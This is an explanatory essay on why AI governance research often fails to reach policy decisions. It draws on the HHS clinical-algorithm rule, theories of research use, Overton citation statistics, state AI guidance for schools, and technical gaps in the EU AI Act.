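# Why AI governance research so often fails to reach the decisions it targets

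## What it means for research to reach a decision

AI governance research is meant to inform how governments, international bodies or companies control the development and use of artificial intelligence. Lawyers, economists, political scientists and computer scientists write it, some at universities and many at think tanks such as the Centre for the Governance of AI in Britain or RAND in the United States. Government institutes also produce it, including Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models. So do AI companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, even though much of the research is about what they should be allowed to do.

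AI governance researchers aim to influence four kinds of decision. Legislatures pass statutes, such as the European Union's AI Act. Agencies write rules under existing statutes. Governments negotiate international agreements, such as the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI. Companies adopt safety policies that say what they will do if a model turns out to be dangerous. A common complaint is that researchers publish a great deal intended to inform these decisions, but little of it reaches them. Writers on environmental policy use the term "knowledge-action gap" for the difference between what people know about a problem and what they do about it. The size of the gap for AI depends on what counts as uptake. A generous definition includes any traceable use of research in a decision, from a citation to an adopted rule.

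### From a kidney formula to a federal rule

Doctors estimate how well a patient's kidneys work with a formula based on the blood level of creatinine, a waste product. Many versions of the formula also adjusted for race, classifying patients as either Black or not Black. The adjustment made Black patients' kidneys appear 16 percent healthier than white patients', although Black Americans are about four times as likely as white Americans to have kidney failure. As a result, fewer Black patients got onto transplant lists.

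The US Department of Health and Human Services recounted all this in August 2022 in a proposed rule published in the Federal Register, *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs and Activities* (2022). The rule would forbid the hospitals, clinics and insurers it covered from discriminating through "clinical algorithms", a term that included anything from a paper flowchart to a complex computer model. The department cited recent research on biased algorithms as a reason for acting, and asked the public whether the rule should extend to other automated tools, such as AI. The final rule, issued in April 2024, requires health organizations to take steps to identify and mitigate discrimination when they use AI and other decision-support tools, as the law firm Crowell & Moring explains in *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care*. The ban on discrimination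 through such tools took effect on May 1, 2025, according to *Section 1557 patient care decision support tools, anti-discrimination compliance* (2025), by the law firm McDermott Will & Schulte.

So research reached a rule. It could have failed to at six points.

First, someone had to ask a question that a regulator could use. A civil-rights office needed to know whether the formula treated one group worse. A study of the formula's accuracy across all patients would have interested kidney specialists but given that office nothing to act on. Next, there had to be a finding, preferably one that fits in a sentence, such as "16 percent healthier". The finding then had to reach officials, which it did partly through the medical profession. The National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology set up a task force that recommended an approach without race, so officials could point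 to a body of specialists and did not have to weigh the studies alone.

It is harder to establish what the officials believed and why. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the department received complaints about states' Crisis Standards of Care, the plans for rationing treatment in an emergency. Some plans used scoring tools that could give disabled patients lower priority. According to an article in the National Law Review, the department first learned of the problem through these complaints. In its own explanation of the proposal, the department put the research first and the rationing plans second. Both accounts may be true, but they differ on how much the studies mattered, and an outsider cannot tell whether the rule would exist without the studies.

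Officials who believe a finding still need the authority to act on it. These officials already had that authority under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which prohibits discrimination in health programs that receive federal money. The timing was also good, because the rule fit the AI priorities that the administration had set by executive order. Political scientists use the term "policy window" for a short period when events make a policy change possible.

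The last stage is implementation. The department said it would review complaints case by case and seek voluntary compliance. KFF's *HHS's Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026), a brief from a health policy research organization, covers a 2026 final rule that ended the department's use of disparate impact, the doctrine that a practice can be discriminatory because of its effects, regardless of intent. The change falls under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, from which Section 1557 takes its ban on race discrimination. A formula that uses race as an input may still be open to challenge. But many biased tools rely instead on variables that happen to correlate with race, and a test of effects matters most for those tools. The ban on discriminatory algorithms could therefore remain in force but apply to far fewer of them.

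Landry (2001) likewise treats the use of research as a process with many stages. In such a process, uptake can be low without any one big cause. If each of the six steps succeeded 70 percent of the time, independently of the others, about 12 percent of findings (0.7 to the sixth power) would get all the way through. The 70 percent figure is invented, and real steps are not independent.

### Kinds of use

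The American sociologist Carol Weiss thought it too narrow to define using research as acting on it. Her 1979 article listed seven meanings of the term, which AcaWiki's *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization* summarizes. In two of them, research leads fairly directly to action: a discovery prompts an application, or officials who agree on a goal look to research for a way to reach it. In another two, people cite research to support a position they already hold, or an agency uses the fact that it sponsors research, for instance to deflect criticism. Weiss also described researchers working out a problem alongside journalists, politicians and interest groups, and research and policy both following the intellectual fashions of the day. The seventh meaning was "enlightenment", in which ideas from research gradually change how people think about an issue.

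Later writers mostly distinguish only three types of research use. In instrumental use, a specific finding changes a specific decision. In conceptual use, research changes how decision-makers understand a problem without settling any one decision. Symbolic use means citing research to justify a decision already made.

The health rule could be an example of any of these uses. If the kidney findings led the department to write a clause it would otherwise have left out, the use was instrumental. If officials had learned from years of such studies that a formula can discriminate, it was conceptual. If the complaints about rationing had already settled the matter and somebody then added the studies to strengthen the case, it was symbolic. The footnotes would look the same in each case. This is a problem for measuring uptake, because the easiest trace to count is the policy citation, a reference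 to a scholarly work in a document from a government, think tank or international body.

Weiss expected little instrumental use, which she thought required an "extraordinary concatenation of circumstances". There must be a well-defined decision, people with the jurisdiction to make it, and an issue that depends at least partly on information. The findings must be clear, well supported and relevant to the specific choice. They must arrive while officials are still deciding, and they must not conflict with strong political interests. The health rule met an unusual number of these conditions in 2024, though the department's change of course suggests that the political condition no longer held two years later. A proposal for, say, an international body to license the training of large AI models meets far fewer of them at the outset, since no office anywhere is responsible for deciding on it.

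Davies and Nutley (2015), in *Guidance in the Development of New Empirical Research*, criticize the standard picture of a single decision-maker who begins with a question, looks for research, weighs it and applies it. The six-link chain closely resembles that picture and is open to the same objection. It helps locate where a particular result got stuck, but it is a poor description of how most officials form their views.

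### Two communities, and the bodies between them

Nathan Caplan's *The Two-Communities Theory and Knowledge Utilization*, also published in 1979, became the best-known account of why research fails to influence policy. Caplan argued that researchers and policymakers live in separate worlds with different values, rewards and languages. A professor earns promotion by publishing something new, with the uncertainties spelled out, and may take three years to do it, while an official may need a legally defensible paragraph by the end of the month. Research can therefore go unused even when neither is lazy or hostile.

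If distance is the trouble, one remedy is to put somebody in the middle. A knowledge broker is a person or team that finds, adapts and carries research to its users. A boundary organization is a more permanent arrangement, a body that works between researchers and decision-makers and answers to both. The political scientist David Guston developed the idea, and Guston, Clark and colleagues (2000), in *Report of the Workshop on Boundary Organizations in Environmental Policy and Science*, give three criteria for it:

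1. It provides the opportunity, and sometimes the incentive, for people to create and use "boundary objects" and "standardized packages".
2. People from both sides take part, along with professionals who often mediate between them.
3. It sits at the frontier between politics and science, with a distinct line of accountability to each.

A boundary object is something that each side can use for its own purposes while it keeps its identity. Guston's example is a patent, which a scientist can use to establish priority and a politician can use to measure how productive research has been. In AI policy, a test of whether a model helps people build weapons might be a boundary object, since researchers can publish the score and a company or regulator can treat it as a trigger for safeguards. A standardized package goes further and changes practice on both sides. For example, a model agreement for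 joint research can change how government scientists and private firms work.

Accountability to both sides is the hardest requirement to meet. Guston took it from principal-agent theory, which deals with what happens when one party, the principal, delegates work to another, the agent, whose knowledge and conduct it cannot fully observe. A boundary organization is an agent with two principals, and it lasts only as long as it satisfies both. One of the workshop's cases was the Health Effects Institute, which supports and reviews research relevant to air pollution rules and is funded jointly by the US Environmental Protection Agency and the car industry. A think tank that answers only to its donors does not qualify, however many officials it meets, and neither does a company's policy team. The workshop's participants treated the idea that boundary organizations help knowledge cross the boundary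 as a hypothesis. They were looking for plausible cases and did not set out to test it.

Researchers and officials can also work without an intermediary through co-production, in which they choose the questions and produce the knowledge together. (Sheila Jasanoff, on whom Guston draws, uses the term more broadly, for the making of knowledge and social order at the same time.) A legislature can also impose a duty to respond, which legally requires the government to answer an adviser's recommendations publicly.

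### Salience, credibility and legitimacy

Officials may receive research and still set it aside. *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2002) proposes that salience, credibility and legitimacy affect whether they use it. The paper draws on studies of water management, agricultural research, El Niño forecasting and fisheries.

Information is salient if it is relevant to a choice the user faces, so a sound report that comes too early or too late can lack salience. Information is credible if the user thinks it scientifically plausible and technically adequate. Few users can check this themselves, so they tend to judge by who took part and which organizations backed the work. Information is legitimate if the user thinks the people who produced it were unbiased and considered the values and concerns of those it affects. All three are perceptions, and Congress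 and a farmer in Zimbabwe may rate the same report quite differently. Cash and colleagues argue that information needs enough of all three with several audiences at once, and that work strong on two can still fail for lack of the third. Improving one can also weaken another. Officials who help to frame a study make it more relevant, but their involvement can make the science look tainted.

A dispute in Washington over AI chips shows how advice can be salient and credible but weak on legitimacy. The Chip Security Act would require a way to verify the location of exported AI chips, in order to prevent smuggling to China. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which opposed the bill, called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". This was an expert judgment rather than a published study, but it was highly salient. The version of the bill that a House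 committee passed that month calls for techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" (quoted in Rehman 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*), so much of the law's effect would depend on who decides what is feasible. The judgment also had a strong claim to credibility, since the association's members include Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips. Its legitimacy was weaker because the association represents companies that would be subject to the rule.

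In November 2026 the association's credibility also came into question. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, told *MIT Technology Review* that Nvidia's representatives had privately said the company could implement the measures. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) gives their reaction, as Foster recounted it, as "yeah, of course we can do this". Foster said that they never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. If Foster's account is right, people who distrusted the association's motives also had reason to doubt its factual claims. In mid-November Congress was still negotiating the bill as part of the annual defense act, with a final text expected in December.

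### Five explanations

People who believe that AI governance research goes largely unused explain it in five ways, one of which puts the belief itself in doubt.

- Researchers answer the wrong questions, so an official with a decision to make finds little in the literature that bears on it.
- Useful research exists, but the link is missing: too few brokers and boundary organizations carry it to the people who could act on it.
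- Politics and organized interests decide, and research counts only where it suits somebody who already has power.
- Governments lack absorptive capacity, the ability to find, understand and apply outside knowledge, and so they waste even good advice that arrives on time.
- Research does arrive, but slowly and by routes that nobody measures, so some of the apparent gap comes from the way people count.

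## How much AI governance research is used, as far as anyone has measured

Four of these five explanations assume that uptake is low. Most of the evidence on uptake comes from Overton, a commercial database launched in 2019 that records which policy documents cite which research. Researchers have used it to measure how often policy documents cite science in general. Nobody appears to have published the equivalent figure for AI governance research, and the existing figures for AI measure other things.

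### How Overton connects papers to policy

Overton's software crawls the websites of governments, intergovernmental organizations, think tanks and charities, and collects what they publish. In June 2025 the collection held about 17.5 million documents from 2,534 sources (Murat, Fang and colleagues, 2026, *Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy*). Governments had published 86 percent of them. Overton defines a policy document as anything written "by or primarily for policymakers" (*Three things we've learned about policy citations*). This includes white papers, draft bills, parliamentary transcripts and clinical guidelines, as well as briefs from think tanks.

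The software picks out text that looks like references, extracts details such as the title and year, and searches for them in Crossref, a registry of scholarly publications. A successful search returns a DOI, the permanent identifier that publishers assign to most journal articles. For references to other policy documents, it searches Overton's own collection instead.

Researchers can follow these links in either direction. If they start with a set of papers, they can calculate the rate of uptake, which is the share of those papers that policy documents cite. If they start with policy documents, they can see what those documents cite but can't calculate a rate, because uncited papers are never counted.

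### Base rates

Fang, Dudek and colleagues (2024), in *Science cited in policy documents*, searched for 18.3 million publications from 2010 to 2019 in the reference lists of policy documents that Overton had collected by June 2020. The publications all had DOIs and appeared in Web of Science, a large index of scholarly work. The policy documents had cited 3.9 percent of them at least once, but the rate varied widely by field.

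| Field | Publications | Share with a policy citation |
|---|---|---|
| Social sciences and humanities | 1.4 million | 12.34% |
| Life and earth sciences | 2.2 million | 5.96% |
| Biomedical and health sciences | 5.9 million | 5.72% |
| Mathematics and computer science | 1.7 million | 0.93% |
| Physical sciences and engineering | 4.7 million | 0.62% |

AI governance research falls partly under the social sciences and humanities and partly under mathematics and computer science, which makes it hard to say what citation rate to expect. If policy documents cited 5 percent of it, that would be more than five times the usual rate for mathematics and computer science, but less than half the usual rate for the social sciences and humanities. Rates also vary widely within these broad fields. A 2021 study that Overton describes found policy citations for 47 percent of papers in development studies,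 but only 0.1 percent in drama and theater.

The rate also varies by type of publication. Fang and colleagues' counts give 0.4 percent for conference papers and 8 percent for review articles. Computer scientists publish much of their best work at conferences, so a technical paper on auditing AI models may start at a disadvantage, however useful it would be to a regulator.

The rate is even lower when only documents from intergovernmental organizations are counted. Asatani, Iwata and colleagues (2025) found in *Influential scientists shape knowledge flows between science and IGO policy* that these documents cite 0.71 percent of papers published since 2015. Yet 93.3 percent of papers connect to such a document indirectly, through chains of citations between papers, so by that measure almost any research could be said to have some influence.

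Climate research is a natural comparison for AI governance research because both deal with global problems on which governments disagree. In *How relevant is climate change research for climate change policy?*, Bornmann, Haunschild and colleagues (2022) found 10,846 policy documents on climate change in Overton. These documents cited 102,372 papers in total. Because the study started from policy documents, it doesn't show what share of climate papers are cited in policy. Three of the same researchers had calculated that share in an earlier study using Altmetric, an older service, and found policy citations for only 1.2 percent of 191,276 climate papers.

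The 1.2 percent for climate research is low, but it is almost four times the rate for research in general. Murat and colleagues report that Altmetric found policy citations for only 0.32 percent of papers across all fields. Comparing the 1.2 percent with Fang and colleagues' 3.9 percent doesn't show that officials neglect climate science, because the two figures come from different databases.

### Counts for AI

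Cabral and Salles-Filho (2024), in *Mapping science in artificial intelligence policy development*, used Overton to survey AI policy documents worldwide. The number of these documents has risen steeply since 2018, with the United States, the European Union and intergovernmental organizations in the lead. They mainly cite research from prestigious journals such as *Nature* and *Science*. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *How does scientific research influence policymaking?*, gathered nearly 10,000 AI policy documents with more than 1.6 million links to research articles.

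So people who write AI policy documents cite a great deal of research. But both teams started from the documents, which means they can't tell how much AI governance research goes uncited. Some of the research cited may also not be about governance. A health ministry's AI strategy might cite dozens of clinical trials and nothing on how to regulate AI.

Le, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs*, built a dataset to test whether language models can predict what happens to AI policies. To check the dataset, they searched official records for the six Congresses since January 2015. Of 82,967 bills, 558 had titles that matched a search for AI, and Congress enacted 14 of those, or 2.5 percent.

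That figure measures how often AI bills become law, not how often research is used, so it can't show that AI governance research fails. A bill based on careful studies can die in committee, while Congress passes another that no researcher proposed. The figure is also hard to interpret as a measure of how AI legislation fares. Most bills on any subject fail, and Le and colleagues give no enactment rate for non-AI bills. Members of Congress often reintroduce failed bills, so one idea can count as several failures. The latest Congress also does not end until January 2027, so its pending bills could still pass.

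The count also depends on titles, so it could easily miss the Chip Security Act, which does not mention AI in its title and which Congress may pass inside the annual defense act. It would also miss the 2024 rule on discrimination by clinical algorithms, because a department issued that rule under a 2010 law. Even when a law is enacted, agencies may not carry it out.

### Where states got their guidance on AI in schools

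The most detailed evidence on AI came out in November 2026 and concerns a modest kind of decision, the guidance that education departments give schools on using AI. Departments in 35 US states and Puerto Rico have issued such guidance since 2023. It is not binding, though schools often treat such documents as if they were. In *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education*, Memon, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) analyzed all 36 sets of guidance, 1,539 pages in total, and traced 5,351 references to 328 distinct sources.

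A "source" here is an organization, a law or a named framework, not a single paper. The researchers searched for web links, names in the text and mentions of other states, and counted each source once per state, however often it appeared. This picks up much that Overton's search for scholarly references would miss, such as federal laws, which have no DOI, and toolkits on nonprofit websites, which usually have none.

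Only five sources appeared in at least half of the documents:

- FERPA, the federal law on student records (29 documents)
- TeachAI, a nonprofit initiative that publishes model guidance for schools (28)
- the US Department of Education (28)
- COPPA, the federal law on children's privacy online (27)
- ISTE, an association for educators who work with technology (20)

Beyond these, the states had few sources in common. Two-thirds of the sources (219 of 328) were each cited by a single state, and no more than eight states cited any one AI-specific framework. On average, two states shared about one in eight of the sources that either cited. States in the same region were no more alike than states far apart.

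Universities, research institutes and think tanks, including Brookings and Stanford's institute for human-centered AI, made up 78 of the 328 sources. They accounted for about 14 percent of all pairings of a state with a source, or three to four per document, compared with 25 percent for nonprofits, advocacy groups and unions.

TeachAI's influence went well beyond citations. Wyoming's guidance copies TeachAI's template word for word, and West Virginia and Utah adapted it. Memon and colleagues compared every state's guidance with TeachAI's and found 6,239 shared ten-word phrases. These phrases overlap, so one copied 100-word passage would count as 91, and the total reflects how much text was copied more than how many separate passages were.

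If uptake means any traceable use in a decision, the Wyoming case is about as strong an example as there could be. But Wyoming copied a template written for education departments to adopt, and Memon and colleagues did not trace how much the template drew on research. The case therefore shows that an outside group can get its words into official AI policy within three years, though it is weaker evidence that research can do the same.

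States also cited one another 61 times. One of the researchers read each passage to see how the citing state had used the other's work. In eight cases it had taken something specific, as when North Dakota built on North Carolina's plan for putting AI into schools. The other 53 were entries in reference lists, footnotes or lists of resources. If officials treat research the same way, most of their citations of research also list a source without taking anything specific from it.

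These findings call for caution. The first author discloses having helped write Washington's guidance, which is among the most cited by other states. Washington, Oregon and North Carolina published early, so other states have had longer to cite them. A state education department that wants advice on chatbots in classrooms is also in a very different position from a legislature considering limits on the most powerful AI models. The department can act without passing a law, and no large company stands to lose much from its advice.

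### What citation counts miss

Most policy documents cite no scholarship on any subject. Murat and colleagues found at least one scholarly reference in only 7.7 percent of the 17.5 million policy documents in the Overton database. The share was 31.0 percent for think tanks, 20.9 percent for intergovernmental organizations and 4.7 percent for governments. It was lower still for some topics in law and politics, where much of AI governance belongs.

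Some policy documents lack citations because of their genre. Bornmann and colleagues point out that legal texts usually contain none, and suggest that documents may cite less the closer they come to an actual decision. Policy briefs often leave references out on purpose. A statute can draw heavily on research without citing any, so citation counts work worst for the kind of decision that many AI governance researchers most want to influence.

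The measured rates also depend partly on software. Overton's method works best on Western-style references and has trouble with those in Japanese and Chinese. Its mix of documents also keeps changing. Szomszor and Adie (2022) found scholarly references in 11.8 percent of Overton's files in 2021. Murat and colleagues' lower figure may partly reflect the many government documents Overton has added since, so it does not show that officials have lost interest in research.

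Even government documents that cite sources often cite no scholarship. Ramirez-Ruiz and Senninger (2026), in *Government policy documents across 185 countries largely cite Global North sources*, looked at 1.2 million government documents with at least one reference. About 52 percent cited only other policy documents, 24 percent cited only scholarship, and the rest cited both. Scholarship still received about three times as many citations in total, 8.7 million against 2.8 million, because the documents that cited it tended to cite a lot of it. But when a ministry gets a finding from another government's report and cites only that report, there is no direct link to the original paper.

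This is a particular problem for AI governance, because think tanks publish so much of the research. Overton files their reports as policy documents, so if a ministry cites one, Overton records one policy document citing another, and the citation isn't counted in base rates such as Fang and colleagues'. Overton probably misses some citations of AI preprints (papers posted online before peer review). It picked up citations of COVID-19 preprints that were only days old, but its software looks for matches in Crossref, and the main preprint server for AI research registers its DOIs with a different agency.

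Citation counts can also make research look more useful than it was. When one AI think tank cites a journal article by researchers at another, that counts as a policy citation even if no official has seen either document. An organization can also cite research without being guided by it. Bornmann and colleagues' list of the organizations that cite the most climate papers includes the Heartland Institute, an American think tank that appears in a database of groups accused of spreading climate disinformation. Its documents cited 12,914 climate papers, while those on the British government's main website cited 4,725.

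Newer papers also have lower citation rates because they have had less time to be cited. By June 2020, policy documents had cited 6.47 percent of the publications from 2010 in Fang and colleagues' sample, but only 0.78 percent of those from 2019. Pooling their yearly counts gives 6.1 percent for 2010 to 2012 and 1.7 percent for 2017 to 2019. Szomszor and Adie found that the research cited in a policy document is about ten years old on average. Much AI governance research was published after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so its citation rate today would be low even if officials valued it as highly as other research.

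Szomszor and Adie also compared Overton's data with what researchers themselves report. Adie founded Overton, so he had an interest in the result. British researchers have to tell their funders what came of their grants, including any influence on policy. Across 67,702 projects, those with more policy citations in Overton tended to report more policy influence, with a correlation of 0.42, where 1 would be a perfect match. Researchers reported some influence on policy for 7.1 percent of projects, but a citation in a policy document or similar text for only 1.2 percent. They have an incentive to overstate their influence, but even if only half of what they claim is real, most of it took some form other than a citation.

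### What it would take to call uptake low

To show that AI governance research is used less than comparable research, one would first need a list of AI governance research, including the reports and preprints that journal indexes leave out. This can be done in a more settled field like public administration, where *Why do some academic articles receive more citations from policy communities?* covers the 30 most-cited journals and reports that 10.1 percent of the research is highly cited by both academics and policy bodies. Being highly cited by both is a much stricter test than having a single policy citation, so the figure cannot be compared with Fang and colleagues' rates. AI governance has no agreed set of core journals, and a list confined to journals would omit much of the work that officials are most likely to see.

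The comparison would then need papers from other fields, such as climate policy or public administration, that match the AI papers in age and type. It would have to use the same database for both and separate government documents from think tank documents. For the technical side of AI governance, even the comparison data are sparse. Szomszor and Adie wanted at least 250 papers with policy citations for each subject and year before they would trust a comparison. The social sciences met that standard 88 percent of the time, and computer science 28 percent.

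Overton holds the policy documents, and open indexes of scholarship hold details of many of the papers, but the list of AI governance research and the matched comparison seem to be missing. Until somebody produces them, the claim that this research has unusually low uptake is a guess. It may be right, but the 3.9 percent figure for science as a whole suggests that most research gets no policy citations, and a young field would look worse than average even if nothing were wrong with it.

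A comparison of rates would still not show what officials did with the research. Finding that out requires reading the citing passages, as Memon and colleagues did for states that cited other states, or interviewing the people who wrote them. Software can help find uncited borrowing. In *Policy Impact Evaluation of Academic Papers Using Text Association Analysis*, Jin and Yan (2025) assess the influence of AI papers by how closely the text of policies resembles them. A paper and a policy can also share wording because both draw on a third document, so a match needs further checking. Decisions inside AI companies would remain largely hidden, because Overton can only crawl what organizations choose to publish.

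## The view that the research does not answer the questions officials face

One explanation for low uptake is that researchers work on questions other than the ones officials have to settle. If so, communicating the research better would help little. The case for this explanation is strongest where a legislature has already passed a law, because officials then have to enforce it and we can check whether anyone has produced the tools they need.

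### Laws that assume missing tools

In *Position*, Reuel, Soder and colleagues (2024) compared what government texts on AI assumed to be technically possible with what researchers could do at the time. The texts were the EU's AI Act, two sets of Chinese rules and two documents from the Biden administration, including its 2023 executive order on AI.

They found requirements throughout the rules that existing methods could not meet or check. Under the AI Act, a company must notify the European Commission if it trains a model with more than 10^25 computing operations, but officials had no way to verify that a large training run was under way. Developers of the most powerful models must also evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools", although no evaluation existed for many kinds of risk. The Act requires training data with "appropriate statistical properties" and attention to bias,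 but researchers have no agreed definition of fairness to measure bias against. The Chinese rules required recommendation services to stop the spread of "negative information", which no technique could do reliably.

Reuel and colleagues asked technical researchers to prioritize the tools that laws already depend on and to work more closely with governments, which they thought had too few technical experts.

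### A duty without an accepted test

Article 50(2) of the AI Act illustrates the problem. Companies whose systems generate audio, images, video or text must mark the output so that software can detect that it is artificial. The marking must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible". The duty began on August 2, 2026, and systems already on the market had until December 2, according to the European Commission's page on its *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*.

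A company that sells an image generator can attach a signed label to an image's metadata, but a screenshot of the image won't include the label. The company can also hide a watermark in the pixels, which may survive a screenshot but not heavy editing. To decide whether the watermark is "robust", an official would need a standard list of edits to try, the share of marked images that a detector should still catch after those edits, and a limit on how often it may flag a genuine photograph, none of which the Act provides.

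*Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026), which was supposed to help, concludes that in most cases no single technique meets all four requirements. Companies that sign the voluntary code must therefore normally use two layers, signed metadata and an invisible watermark. Plain text cannot carry metadata, so a watermark is enough for it, even though it may be less reliable. A company may later switch to another technique if it proves, on "recognised performance evaluation methods and benchmarks", that the new one works at least as well. Until such benchmarks emerge, companies can show compliance through their own documented tests, which the authorities may review.

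Research did reach this code, which cites "scientific reports" for the view that only a combination of techniques will work. But officials lack an agreed way to measure whether the techniques work. Each company can choose which edits to test and what counts as a pass, and an official who doubts the result has no neutral test to run. A researcher who built a benchmark that regulators accepted would be answering a question that has a known user and arises from a legal duty.

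### Progress and delay since 2024

Some of the demands that Reuel and colleagues listed no longer exist. President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, so anyone who had spent 2024 designing tests for it lost their intended user.

European lawmakers have kept the AI Act's requirements but moved the deadlines. The Act relies on harmonized standards, technical documents that explain how to meet its requirements for "high-risk" systems such as those used in hiring. A company that follows the standards is legally presumed to comply. CEN and CENELEC, the European bodies responsible for the standards, fell behind, and in October 2025 they adopted exceptional measures to finish them by the end of 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). Three months later, CADE's *Commission prepares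 fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards* reported that several standards were expected only by April 2027 and that some governments wanted to freeze parts of the Act until they arrived. Some standards were still unavailable in July 2026, according to *From Skill Extraction to Multistakeholder Recommendation* (2026), a paper on job-matching software.

*Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, lists the late standards and compliance tools among the main problems in applying the Act. Lawmakers responded by postponing the high-risk rules, a change that has been in force since July 2026. The rules will now apply to stand-alone systems from December 2, 2027, 16 months later than planned, and to systems built into products from August 2, 2028. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the delay is meant to give policymakers more time to produce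 standards, tools and guidelines.

A shortage of usable technical guidance therefore helped delay a major law, which is good evidence for the view. But the shortage may not have been one of research. The standards bodies asked for a small group of experts already involved to finish the six most delayed drafts, rather than commissioning new studies. This suggests that much of the difficulty lay in agreeing on a text.

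Research also cannot supply some of the missing answers. *Governance-as-Code* (2026) turns the Act's technical duties into 43 checks that a computer can run, and identifies seven places where requirements written for predictive AI do not work for systems built on language models. It argues that existing tools cannot verify those duties for generative systems. But to write the checks, the researchers had to replace the Act's general wording with explicit numbers, and they acknowledge that others could reasonably read the law differently. An experiment can measure how biased a hiring tool is, but someone with authority has to decide how much bias the law should tolerate.

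### What researchers study instead

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examines 9,439 papers on generative AI, written from January 2020 to March 2025 at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. The researchers used a language model to help classify 1,178 of these as research on safety and reliability. Across the full set, they credited each institution with a fraction of each paper equal to its share of the authors, which gave the companies a total of 1,527 papers and the universities 3,578.

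The companies published less but were cited more, with 119,845 citations against 78,858 for the universities. Google DeepMind alone had more citations than the top four universities combined. Corporate safety research increasingly dealt with aligning and testing models before release. Research on ethics and bias came mostly from universities.

Strauss and colleagues looked for work on what happens after AI systems are released by searching titles and abstracts for keywords in eight areas, including medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and copyright. Only 67 corporate papers (4 percent) and 217 academic papers (6 percent) matched. None covered addiction to chatbots or the relationships people form with them, although Character.AI already faced lawsuits over teenagers who had harmed themselves.

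These percentages are shares of all the generative AI papers, including many that have nothing to do with governance. As a share of safety papers alone, the figure would be about one in six, by a rough calculation from the study's table. The search keywords were also narrow. Those for medicine were "hospital", "health insurance" and "clinician", which could miss a paper about diagnosing patients. The sample also leaves out think tanks, government institutes and all other universities, which produce much of the research meant for officials. The study is better evidence about the priorities of leading AI laboratories than about AI governance research as a whole.

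Strauss and colleagues trace the gap partly to a lack of access to data. Companies hold the records of how people use their systems and have legal and commercial reasons not to publish what those records show, so outsiders have to work from news reports and a few released chat logs. If that is right, urging academics to be more relevant will not help much unless they get access. Strauss and colleagues propose giving academics limited samples, accredited auditors deeper access, and regulators the power to demand records.

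Researchers often don't recommend any action, even when their subject is practical. *The Policy Deficit in AI x Social-Emotional Learning Research* (Tran, Liu and Nguyen, 2026) reviewed 65 peer-reviewed papers on AI and the teaching of skills such as managing emotions. Of these, 47 (72 percent) stated no implication for policy. Journal papers stated one far more often than conference papers did (45.7 percent compared with 3.3 percent). The 18 papers that stated one made 31 recommendations. Most of the recommendations used words such as "must" or "need to", but very few specified when or where they applied.

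An official drafting state guidance on AI in schools would find little to copy in these papers. TeachAI, by contrast, offered a finished template, and Wyoming used it word for word. However, the review covers a small area of research, and 39 of its 65 papers mainly developed or tested something, often with no reason to advise a ministry. The review also did not check whether officials used the papers with recommendations more than the others.

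### Findings that may not hold up

Research that addresses the right question can still be wrong. In *Reproducibility*, Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025) argue that AI researchers publish so quickly, and under such weak standards, that officials struggle to tell which results to trust. They call this a low "signal-to-noise ratio", meaning too few papers with reproducible findings compared with those without. They fear that companies, which know more about their own systems than any regulator does, can exploit the confusion. Worldwide publications in information and computer science rose 72 percent between 2019 and 2024, to about 819,000 a year.

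Three proposed remedies come from other sciences. Researchers would preregister their experiments, which means stating the hypothesis and method publicly before seeing any results. They would also use larger samples, and they would publish negative results so that officials hear about the methods that failed.

A reproducibility crisis in AI is plausible, but the paper does not measure one. Its examples of failure come from other fields, such as psychology, where an attempt to repeat 100 studies succeeded for only 36 percent. Its evidence on AI consists of warnings from other researchers and an admittedly imperfect measure, the number of conference papers that mention the code-sharing site GitHub.

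One of its examples also counts against the idea that officials ignore weak research. In 2010 the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reported that growth falls sharply once a country's debt passes certain levels. Others later found errors in the calculations, but by then, according to Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams, governments had used the paper to support austerity in Britain and a eurozone treaty with a debt limit of 60 percent of GDP. That limit dates from the Maastricht Treaty of 1992, so the paper's use in the eurozone case was at most symbolic. Even so, few sound papers get as much attention from governments.

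People who try to influence AI policy do not seem to avoid unreviewed work. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 2,664 public comments on 40 US federal proposals and requests for information about AI, and found that preprints made up 41.9 percent of the research citations. It also reports an earlier finding that citation of preprints in AI policy documents rose from 5 percent in 2015 to 40 percent in 2024. Poor research standards may well lead officials to use the wrong findings, but there is little sign that they stop officials from using research.

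### How much evidence should come first

When evidence is thin, officials have to decide whether to wait for more. Anne Flanagan, a former EU policymaker, told a 2025 conference session that a lack of evidence makes it hard to legislate for technologies that have not fully materialized (Digital Watch, *WS #288 An AI Policy Research Roadmap for Evidence-Based AI Policy*, 2025). California's governor, Gavin Newsom, gave a similar reason for vetoing SB 1047, a 2024 bill on the risks of advanced models, saying the state's approach had to rest on "empirical evidence and science".

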